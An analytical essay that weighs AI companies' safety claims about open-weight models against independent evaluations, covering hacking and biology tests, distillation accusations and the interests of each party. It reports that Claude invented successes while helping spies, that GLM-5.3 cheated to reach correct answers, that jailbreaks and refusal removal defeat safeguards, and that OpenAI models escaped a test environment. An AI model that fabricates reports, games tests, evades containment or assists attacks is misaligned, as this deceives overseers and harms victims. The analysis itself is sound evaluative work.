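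On the other hand, Anthropic included details that made its product look bad. Claude had helped spies for long enough to let them into several organisations. It had also exaggerated its successes and sometimes invented them, such as by reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic could have left these failures out if it had only wanted to advertise Claude's power. But the warning was also good publicity, and Anthropic ended by recommending that security teams try AI for defence.

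LeCun's explanation of the motive has less support. Anthropic did not mention open-weight models in the report or ask for any law. It called for better safeguards, better detection and more sharing of threat information between companies. Regulation prompted by the alarm might still have burdened open-weight developers more than closed-model companies, so the interest LeCun pointed to was real, but nothing in the report shows that Anthropic wrote it for that purpose.

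The case's implications for open-weight models are less obvious than either side suggested. The safeguards failed, which counts against the idea that keeping a model closed prevents serious misuse. But Anthropic could at least see the attack, ban the accounts and warn the victims while it investigated over the following ten days. If the spies had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would not have seen the attack.

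The same difference affects which attacks become public. Closed-model companies can find misuse in their own records, so reports of AI-assisted attacks will tend to feature closed models even if attackers use open ones just as often. A shortage of reports about open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that attackers avoid them. In this case, a Chinese group chose an American closed model, although it could have downloaded Chinese open-weight models for free. It may have found Claude more capable. If so, open-weight models would have become more attractive to such groups as they caught up.

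Anthropic went beyond its evidence when it wrote that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models", since it acknowledged in the same sentence that it could see only how people used Claude. The claim may be right, but checking it would require investigating other models.

### Accusations of distillation

During 2026, both companies accused Chinese developers of copying their models through distillation. These accusations concern how rivals built their models and bear only indirectly on whether the models are dangerous. Amodei wrote in Anthropic's July statement that the authoritarian state behind the copying mattered far more than whether the resulting weights were open.

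In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. On 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

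VentureBeat's *Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used 24,000 fake accounts* describes some of Anthropic's reasons for blaming particular companies. Anthropic said that technical details attached to some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that it detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way, before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, which leaves about 3 million for DeepSeek and Moonshot together. The total number of exchanges therefore provides little information about Moonshot's K3, the model that later caused most of the controversy.

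More accusations followed through the year:

- In June, Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of the largest such campaign yet against it, in a letter that Reuters saw. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, reported the allegation for the Chinese state-run *Global Times*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder".
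- On 8 September, US agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Anthropic separately attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs.
- At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation on a wide scale, as Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported.

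Anthropic and OpenAI stood to gain from these accusations. If buyers and officials believe that Chinese developers reached the frontier by copying, the case for sanctions becomes stronger and the Chinese models look less impressive. But the companies would also have good reason to complain if the accusations were true. Anthropic later gave up some revenue to make copying harder, which suggests that it believed its own accusations.

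The agencies also make this accusation in their advisory, and unlike the companies, they don't sell AI models. The advisory is stronger support if the agencies had their own evidence than if they relied on what the companies gave them. But the US government has its own rivalry with China.

Even if every account was fraudulent, the totals do not measure how much the copying helped. Sixteen million exchanges could have made up a large or small part of a model's later training. EconoTimes pointed out that the figures also do not measure how widespread distillation is in China's AI industry.

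The Decoder suggested that the government tests of K3 fit the accusation that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable. K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly on advanced hacking. Anthropic's filters block answers about advanced hacking, so a model trained on Claude's outputs would have had few such examples to learn from. The pattern is suggestive, but Moonshot might instead have put less effort into that skill. If The Decoder's explanation is right, distillation passed on Claude's ordinary abilities more readily than its most dangerous ones, at least where the filters worked.

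Outsiders cannot inspect the account records, but they could test the accusation by downloading an open-weight model and comparing its answers with Claude's on thousands of questions. In the 2025 interview with Schneider, Amodei said that distilled models often pick up the mannerisms of the original, and hoped someone would turn this into a statistical test. Researchers would have to allow for innocent similarity, because the public internet contains a lot of text written by Claude, and any developer may have trained on it.

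### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

In July 2026 Anthropic and AE Studio, an AI research company, published work that could make open release safer. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a way to confine dangerous knowledge to parts of a model that its developer can later delete. They call it GRAM, and it works roughly as follows:

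1. Before training, the developer adds a small module to the model for each sensitive subject, such as virology.
2. When the model trains on virology texts, most of the learning goes into the virology module, and the rest of the model changes less often or not at all.
3. When it trains on ordinary texts, a module is sometimes switched on at random, so that the model learns to work well with or without it.
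4. After training, the developer can delete the virology module and leave the rest of the model in place.

A developer could already get a similar result by leaving dangerous texts out of the training data, but would need to train a separate model for each combination of subjects. With four modules, one training run gives sixteen combinations.

The researchers tested GRAM on a model with 800 million parameters and four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module removed the knowledge almost as well as never training on the subject. The removal also withstood attempts to restore the knowledge by further training. When the researchers used a different method, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, further training restored almost all of it. When half of the training texts had no subject label, as often happens with real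 data, GRAM removed knowledge better than filtering did.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss shows why it matters how completely the data is removed. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the model's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Thinning out the data had little visible effect, as gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model whose biology data had not been halved.

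Roland and colleagues trained models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters and compared each with an ordinary model of the same size. Encouragingly, the larger models fell further behind their ordinary counterparts on the deleted subject, but they still performed better on it than the smaller ones did. Roland and colleagues call the research preliminary, and their largest model had less than a five-hundredth of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters. Anthropic has not used the method in the models it sells.

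This finding comes close to going against a closed-model company's interests, because if developers could delete the most dangerous knowledge before publishing the weights, one of the main arguments for restricting open-weight models would become weaker. Amodei pointed to this research in his July statement. AE Studio's newsletter passed on an argument for building the world's most capable open-weight model in America, with the dangerous capabilities removed.

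But the method also has commercial uses for closed models. Roland and colleagues introduce it with the example of a service that gives advanced virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory and withholds it from everyone else. AE Studio's newsletter quoted Fortune describing a future in which companies sell one model with "different capability tiers" for different customers. Anthropic could therefore profit from the research even if no one used it for an open release.

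The paper and code are public, so other researchers can repeat the experiments, and the smaller ones need only modest computing power. The most important open question may be whether deleted knowledge stays out of reach once people use the model. Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text, and had not yet worked out how to train them to follow instructions. In OpenAI's study, much of the tuned model's improvement in biology came from web browsing. A model without its virology module might likewise retrieve some of the missing information online, and the published experiments do not test how much that would help an attacker.

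## Do independent evaluations agree with the companies?

Outsiders can check a company's finding by exact replication, which repeats the original test with the same model, questions and settings, or by conceptual replication, which tests the same claim by another method. Exact replication can expose an error or an invented number, but only conceptual replication can show that the result depended on an unfair design choice. If a conceptual replication's result differs from the company's, though, it may be hard to tell which test was flawed.

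CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reproduced two scores that Z.ai had reported, but it suggests that the company's broader claim about coding ability was too generous. CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that Z.ai, a Beijing company, released in June 2026. The two reproduced scores were on tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics. Z.ai had also placed the model's coding ability between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a private programming test that CAISI had written itself, GLM-5.2 scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6.

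### Why outsiders can check only part of the work

Outsiders can run an open-weight model on their own machines, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and nobody else can alter or withdraw their copy. The tests can also be cheap. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro, and about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models.

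Testers can still get different scores from the same weights. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI's report also gave the model 21.4% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published later that month, reported 24% for the same model. A gap of two or three points between evaluators may therefore reflect their settings more than the models.

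The companies' own studies are harder to repeat. OpenAI keeps its retrained version of gpt-oss private, and Anthropic has not published the 24 questions about biological weapons it asked DeepSeek's R1-0528. Other researchers can retrain gpt-oss themselves or write new questions, but a different result would not show that the company was wrong, because their training or questions would also differ. Government testers create the same problem when they keep questions private, as CAISI does with its tests of safeguards.

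Closed models are also unreliable baselines for comparison. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers update closed models, sometimes without notice, and eventually retire them. On one test of recognising prime numbers, scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 half of that study because OpenAI no longer offers either version of GPT-3.5. Testers also reach a closed model through a system with hidden instructions and filters, so they may be unable to tell whether the model or a filter produced a refusal.

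Sometimes a model needed for comparison becomes unavailable. In June 2026, around the time Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

A closed model's safeguards can prevent outsiders from measuring what it can do, even when the model is commercially available. The nonprofit SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. AISI and CAISI avoided this problem by testing US models with some safeguards switched off, which requires the developer's cooperation.

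### Are open-weight models capable of harm?

Warnings about open-weight models usually claim that the models are capable of harm, that their safeguards fail, and that they add risk beyond what already exists. Anthropic made all three claims about Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model could build complete software attacks on its own, that simple techniques defeated its safeguards, and that these weak safeguards significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious actors.

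The evidence is strongest on capability, at least for hacking. AISI, CAISI and the security company Irregular each compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. Irregular's comparison is in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it tested | Closed models with similar results | Lag in release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
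| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Building exploits and solving hacking challenges | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Irregular | Short tasks, multi-stage attacks and open-ended research | GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro (all more reliable) | Not estimated |

The three teams used largely different tests, so their agreement is better evidence than if they had all run the same benchmark. AISI also found DeepSeek's V4-Pro about five months behind on the short tasks. It put the overall gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI and CAISI do not sell models, though their governments have their own interests.

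A lag of this kind measures how long an open model took to match an earlier closed model, so it does not predict how soon open models will match today's best closed model. AISI made this point about Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever recorded.

Two other security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, were more impressed by GLM-5.2. They found it on par with leading US models at investigating security incidents and finding software flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The results may differ because the companies tested different tasks. Finding a flaw is one step in an attack, and Irregular found that GLM-5.2 got through the early stages of many multi-stage attacks but completed none.

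The joint UK and US test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, from exploring the network to stealing its data, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the leading US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models had done so in six and seven of ten attempts.

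One success in ten attempts proves that K3 can complete the attack but gives only a rough idea of how often. If the attempts were independent, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. TechInformed noted that the later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Reaching step 17 therefore does not mean that K3 got halfway.

K3 also scored 32% on ExploitBench, eight points above GLM-5.2. The benchmark covers 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and models earn credit for each stage of an attack they reach. The most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. K3 never reached it, while the best US models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

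CAISI combines results like these into a single score. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, and assumes that the chance of success depends on the difference between them:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise a model's chance of completing a task from 50% to about 91%. K3's combined score is less certain than the other models' because it comes from ExploitBench alone. The evaluators ran only some tests because of how K3 was hosted, and Moonshot had not yet released the weights.

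The evaluations have flaws that bias their results in opposite directions. The Last Ones has a planted route for an attacker, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers gave each model its initial access. These conditions make every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-defended company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and said it had probably underestimated them slightly. An attacker with time and money could train them further for hacking, which could shorten the real lag.

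CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model twelve days before Anthropic published its own analysis, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledged. Later tests found a clear improvement over earlier models. At the end of October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The same week, Irregular reported that the model had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

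In separate tests, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model also cheated to get some answers right. Evaluators therefore need to check how a model reached an answer before counting it as evidence of skill.

Z.ai largely agreed with the warnings, in a statement that was also good advertising for its model. When it announced GLM-5.3 in August, it said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

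In Anthropic's analysis, Fasano and colleagues introduced GLM-5.3 by comparing it with Mythos Preview, which the company had announced in April. They did not write that the two models were equally capable, but a hurried reader might think so, and independent evidence gives that impression less support. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an estimate from the research group Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that means January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared.

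### Do their safeguards fail?

Fasano and colleagues reported that simple attacks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on.

CAISI's results for the older GLM-5.2 were more mixed. The model refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose. Public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of CAISI's ten practical tasks in building exploits. It refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks either, according to The Next Web. AISI and CAISI also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

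The wording of the tasks probably explains much of the difference. A security team might legitimately ask for a working exploit, so a model that has learned to refuse only obviously malicious requests will usually help, even when the request comes from an attacker who leaves out the malicious purpose.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than US models did, though less often than the other Chinese models it tested. CAISI used different questions and models from Anthropic's 2025 comparison of R1-0528 with two Claude models, but found the same pattern. It graded whether the models complied and how much detail they gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

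All of these tests left the models' trained refusals in place. CAISI described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, since anyone who runs the weights can remove the refusals. It did not test a version without them. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point included models with their refusals removed in a pilot benchmark on terrorist misuse and found that they had almost no guardrails left.

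Independent work therefore supports the claim that open-weight safeguards fail, but it gives less support to the suggestion that closed models are secure. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, stated that sophisticated attackers could still bypass models' safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time, but an attacker can keep trying. The Next Web reported that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

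Opus 4.7 often refused SaferAI's evaluators, which fits Anthropic's account of its own safeguards. But a model that refuses so often may also refuse people defending a network, as commercial models did when Hugging Face tried to analyse its July breach. Fasano and colleagues reported only that simple attacks on Claude failed, so it is unclear how well Claude would resist more elaborate ones. The lasting advantage of a closed model is that its developer can fix a weakness once someone finds it.

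### Do they add risk beyond what already exists?

How much risk a new model adds depends on what an attacker would otherwise have used.

The new open-weight models clearly offer attackers more than older ones did. K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on the simulated network, and GLM-5.3 roughly doubled its predecessor's score for attack code in the Japanese test. The best closed models did much better than K3 at the same tasks, but they were tested with safeguards switched off, and most attackers can use them only with safeguards on.

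The most relevant comparison for policy is between open-weight models and safeguarded closed models, but there appears to be no independent test of this kind. Evaluators could give two groups of skilled people the same targets, time and money, let one group use closed models as sold and the other use open-weight models with their refusals removed, and compare the damage. AISI and CAISI instead measured what models can do by themselves, mostly with the closed models' outer safeguards switched off. That is a sensible way to measure capability, but it overstates how much a closed model helps an ordinary attacker and so may understate what an open-weight model adds.

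AISI argues that the lag is worth measuring because it gives defenders time to prepare. While only closed models have a dangerous ability, their developers can restrict who uses it, and defenders can use it to find and fix flaws first. On one measure, the lag was only about three months. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April 2026, and K3 completed it once in July, though K3 was still far less reliable than the best closed models.

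The best closed models have since improved. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, had broken into a better-protected simulated network with no planted route in every completed run. AISI expects to test other developers' models in future, so it is not yet known how open-weight models would do on this network. If the earlier lag held, an open-weight model might succeed around the middle of 2027, but AISI has warned against using past lags to predict whether open models will match sudden jumps.

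None of these tests measures how much open-weight models help defenders, a benefit Fasano and colleagues also acknowledged. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its own defence in July, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can prevent millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, telling reporters that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Both claims concern how quickly organisations adapt, which testing a model on a simulated network cannot settle.

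### What the biology tests can show

Evaluators cannot ethically test whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, so they use substitutes. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the substitutes that eight AI companies used. Written question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

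Ho and Berg argued that a low score on these benchmarks is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous because a novice who can get correct answers still needs equipment, materials and practical skill. They considered the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative of the common benchmarks. It tests whether models can solve practical laboratory problems, and expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Even for this test, Ho and Berg were reluctant to conclude that a model that outscored the experts would help a novice succeed.

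They had more doubts about ProtocolQA, the error-finding test that OpenAI later kept among its criteria for gpt-oss. Its designers insert the errors into published instructions, and a real attacker could look up the correct version.

Companies disclose too little about many of their other tests for outsiders to judge them. For one trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times a baseline score of 25%, or 125%, but did not explain whether scores could go above 100%. Ho and Berg accepted that companies must hide some dangerous details, but thought a scoring range was unlikely to be one of them. They concluded that readers mostly had to take the companies' word for the results. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding precautions for Opus 4, because the tests could not rule out the danger.

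Ho and Berg also wrote that physical experiments were probably necessary to answer sceptics. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports one such experiment, a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and some without. The two groups began with similar experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale. AI help made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

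This is the best evidence against the assumption that a model's good answers lead directly to good laboratory work, but it does not rule out a worthwhile benefit from AI. If 10% of novices would succeed without AI and 20% with it, a trial with about 76 people in each group would detect the difference only about 40% of the time. The models tested are also more than a year old, so a null result for them cannot show that the much stronger models of late 2026 are safe.

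AI helped novices much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), accuracy was about 5% for people with ordinary internet access and over 17% for those who also had AI. The paper reports this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the accuracy rate was about 3.4 times higher. On one coding task, the average score was 0.17 without AI and 0.78 with it. But the AI group did no better on long written questions about virology, scoring 0.53 compared with 0.58 without AI.

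Both trials compared people who had AI with people who didn't. Neither measured how much an open-weight model adds for someone who could already use a closed one, so the trials are more relevant to whether AI is dangerous in biology than to whether releasing weights increases the danger.

### Claim by claim

The table sets some of the companies' specific claims beside the closest independent evidence.

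| Company's claim | Independent evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: GLM-5.3 can build complete software attacks | CAISI, Japan's institute and Irregular all found strong hacking ability | Largely supported |
| Anthropic: R1-0528 was about six months behind US models in most areas | AISI measured six to ten months for open-weight models of that period | Broadly supported, for hacking only |
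| Anthropic: R1-0528 refused fewer questions about biological weapons than Claude | CAISI found the same pattern with newer models and other questions | Supported in direction; the original questions remain private |
| Anthropic: simple techniques usually defeat GLM-5.3's safeguards | Tests of GLM-5.2 gave mixed results, depending on how testers worded the task | Plausible; the exact rates need checking |
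| Anthropic: other frontier models, unlike GLM-5.3, have meaningful safeguards | SaferAI found Opus 4.7 very strict, but Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks in two other closed models | Partly supported |
| Anthropic: GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what attackers can do | It is stronger than earlier open-weight models, but the comparison with safeguarded closed models is missing | Unresolved |
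| OpenAI: a retrained gpt-oss stays below the High level in biology | SecureBio helped with some tests and METR reviewed the methods, but the retrained model is private | No exact replication possible |

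## Do the other parties to the debate have stakes of their own?

Many of the people who dispute or test the closed-model companies' warnings also have something to gain from the answer. Their findings need the same checks as Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

### Companies that gain from openness

Nvidia makes money when people run AI models, whoever developed them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave this as a reason to let US companies use open models from any country: "Whenever there's more use, you'll have to sell a lot more NVIDIA computers" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, Fortune). The company plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026), a professor at Cornell, suggests that Nvidia also benefits if many companies train and run models, because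 none of them may then grow large enough to design its own chips, as Google has.

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing models and data, so its business depends on developers continuing to release them. After OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million, which Artzi took to be a request for a gift to the platform. Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai sell access to their own open-weight models and would lose foreign customers if governments judged the models dangerous. Artzi thinks Chinese industrial policy probably supports these developers too, but admits that outsiders can only guess how much.

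Meta's interests have changed over time, so one can check whether its safety arguments changed with them. From 2023 it released the open-weight Llama models, which gave it influence while rivals earned more by selling access. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, warned of "novel safety concerns" and wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta also delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary in favour of open models, said that such choices "aren't just commercial".

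A year later Meta changed course again. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay supporting openness. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggested that Meta might be trying to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, reported that Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October, a few days after launching its stronger Muse Wonder models, which it kept closed.

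This pattern is consistent with a company giving models away when it is behind and charging for them when it catches up, but it could also result from concern about safety, because the strongest models call for the most caution. Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open behind K3 and GLM-5.3, which anyone could already download, so its release probably added less risk than releasing an equally capable model a year earlier would have. Meta also gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training.

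Meta's position on distillation is harder to explain by principle. Zuckerberg defended it in his essay, writing that "you can learn from anything you can observe", according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). But the licence for Muse Spark Open restricts what users may do with the model's outputs, and Lambert thinks it is legally unclear whether other developers can safely train on them.

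### A risk framework from an open-weight developer

In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published guidance on how developers should assess a model before releasing its weights. Three of the eight contributors to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), work for Z.ai.

Much of the advice would make Z.ai's work harder. Tse and colleagues write that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its developer cannot monitor or withdraw it. They want developers to test what a well-resourced attacker could get a model to do by retraining it, and to hold back any model that crosses certain "red lines".

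Other parts of the framework are more convenient. It would require only light checks for models well below the closed frontier. It also cites Z.ai's own statement in presenting the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, because the model went to vetted security partners before the public. Anthropic, a competitor, had already reported that simple attacks got past the model's safeguards most of the time.

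The most questionable choice is to omit loss of control from the list of risks that openness might worsen. Loss of control means an AI system acting in ways that people can no longer stop or correct. Tse and colleagues explain that there is no substantial evidence that releasing weights increases this risk more than selling access does, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears.

This argument has some merit. A model that resisted human control would be dangerous on its developer's own servers, perhaps before any release. The models that escaped their test environment in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI. Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model's internal workings, which might help them detect such resistance early.

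But a lack of evidence is reassuring only if researchers have looked where they would probably have found some. The first direct evidence might be a real loss of control, and by then nobody could recall the weights. Elsewhere, the framework accepts most of the reasons for concern. It warns that users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, even with harmless data. It also states that openness widens every category of threat it lists, and one of those categories includes the example of a model's own misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour its developers did not intend.

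If a closed model began to misbehave, its developer could shut down the servers running it, though that would not help if the model had already copied itself elsewhere. An open-weight developer could not shut down copies that other people run. Tse and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue for stricter thresholds against misuse. It is also a good reason to list loss of control as a risk of uncertain size.

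The omission may matter less in practice than it seems, because the red lines, which come from a companion framework, include loss of control. A developer following the advice should still hold back a model that crossed the loss-of-control line, but would get little help deciding how much more caution an open release requires. The omission serves Z.ai's interests, but someone with no stake could make the same choice, and Concordia does not sell models.

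### Academics, governments and evaluators

Artzi calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", including Artzi's own. University researchers can rarely afford to train a large model, and they need the weights to study how one works. This dependence gives them a reason to play down the dangers of releasing weights. But researchers who want special access to closed models have a reason to stay on good terms with the developers.

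Artzi also works for Google DeepMind. The essay's first footnote discloses this and explains that Artzi wrote it only as a Cornell professor and avoided discussing Google. As a result, the essay examines the motives of others in the debate but leaves out Google, which sells closed models and gives away smaller ones.

In the essay, Artzi defends openness but also raises problems with it. Artzi likens an open model's safeguards to leaving a pistol on a table and a closed model's to locking it in a cabinet, and asks who will pay to train open models. Artzi points out that if the accusations of distillation are true, closed-model companies have already paid part of the cost.

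Government testers do not sell models, but their departments have policies to defend. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also administers export controls and the Entity List. An alarming report on a Chinese model would support restrictions by the department, while a report that the model lagged behind would support the claim that the United States is winning. These interests conflict on capability, but a finding that Chinese safeguards are weak would serve both. CAISI's published results do not all suit one side, since it confirmed two of the scores Z.ai had reported for GLM-5.2. The UK's AISI depends on American companies' cooperation to test their models with safeguards switched off.

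Nonprofit evaluators need access and money. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the gpt-oss review, and an evaluator in that position has a reason to soften its criticism. Philanthropic grants free evaluators from relying on companies for money, but a funder worried about AI catastrophes may prefer applicants who share the worry. An organisation that studies one danger may also find it harder to raise money after concluding that the danger is small.

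### The 2023 critique of bioterrorism research

A pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, made a charge of this kind in *Propaganda or Science* (1a3orn, 2023) against *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper argued that some highly capable models may be too dangerous to release openly. 1a3orn checked whether its citations on biological risk showed that AI gives people information they could not easily find elsewhere, and that a lack of such information is a real obstacle to making a biological weapon.

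1a3orn judged that none of the cited works provided good evidence. Several were background material, policy statements or speculation. Anthropic had described more than 150 hours of testing with biosecurity experts and concluded that AI models without safeguards could help a bad actor more than the internet alone could, but it had not published the data.

The main experiment asked three groups of students without graduate training in science to learn from chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named possible viruses and discussed ways to obtain them. But no group tried the same task with a search engine, so the experiment could not show whether the chatbots helped more than a search engine would have. A follow-up study, which also had no control group, used a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 with its refusals removed and extra training on virology. After critics objected,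 the researchers issued a revised version stating that the virology training had made almost no difference, but 1a3orn found no experiment in it to support that.

1a3orn then traced the money, much of which came from Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker:

| Recipient | Connection to the evidence | Approximate grants |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Employed two authors of the student experiment | $1.4 million |
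| Helena | Think tank linked to a cited policy statement | $0.5 million |
| An individual researcher | Wrote a cited overview of AI and biological misuse | $77,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | Cited the student experiment in its own report | At least $4 million |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Published the policy paper | At least $5 million |

The grants total about $11 million. Most went to whole organisations, so the list does not show that Open Philanthropy paid for these papers or asked for their conclusions. 1a3orn suggested that the funder might have sincerely wanted to know about the risk and received badly designed studies, or that it might have wanted citations to support a policy it already favoured. 1a3orn thought the truth could also be somewhere between the two.

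Several of the people involved replied in the comments. A co-author of the Llama 2 study agreed that a search-engine control would have made it more rigorous. The team had considered one and decided against it. The co-author also accepted that the study did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk, but stood by its warning that future ones could act as cheap expert tutors. The co-author suggested that anyone confident that AI would not help bioterrorists should also be willing to bet that it would do almost nothing for drug research over the next three to ten years.

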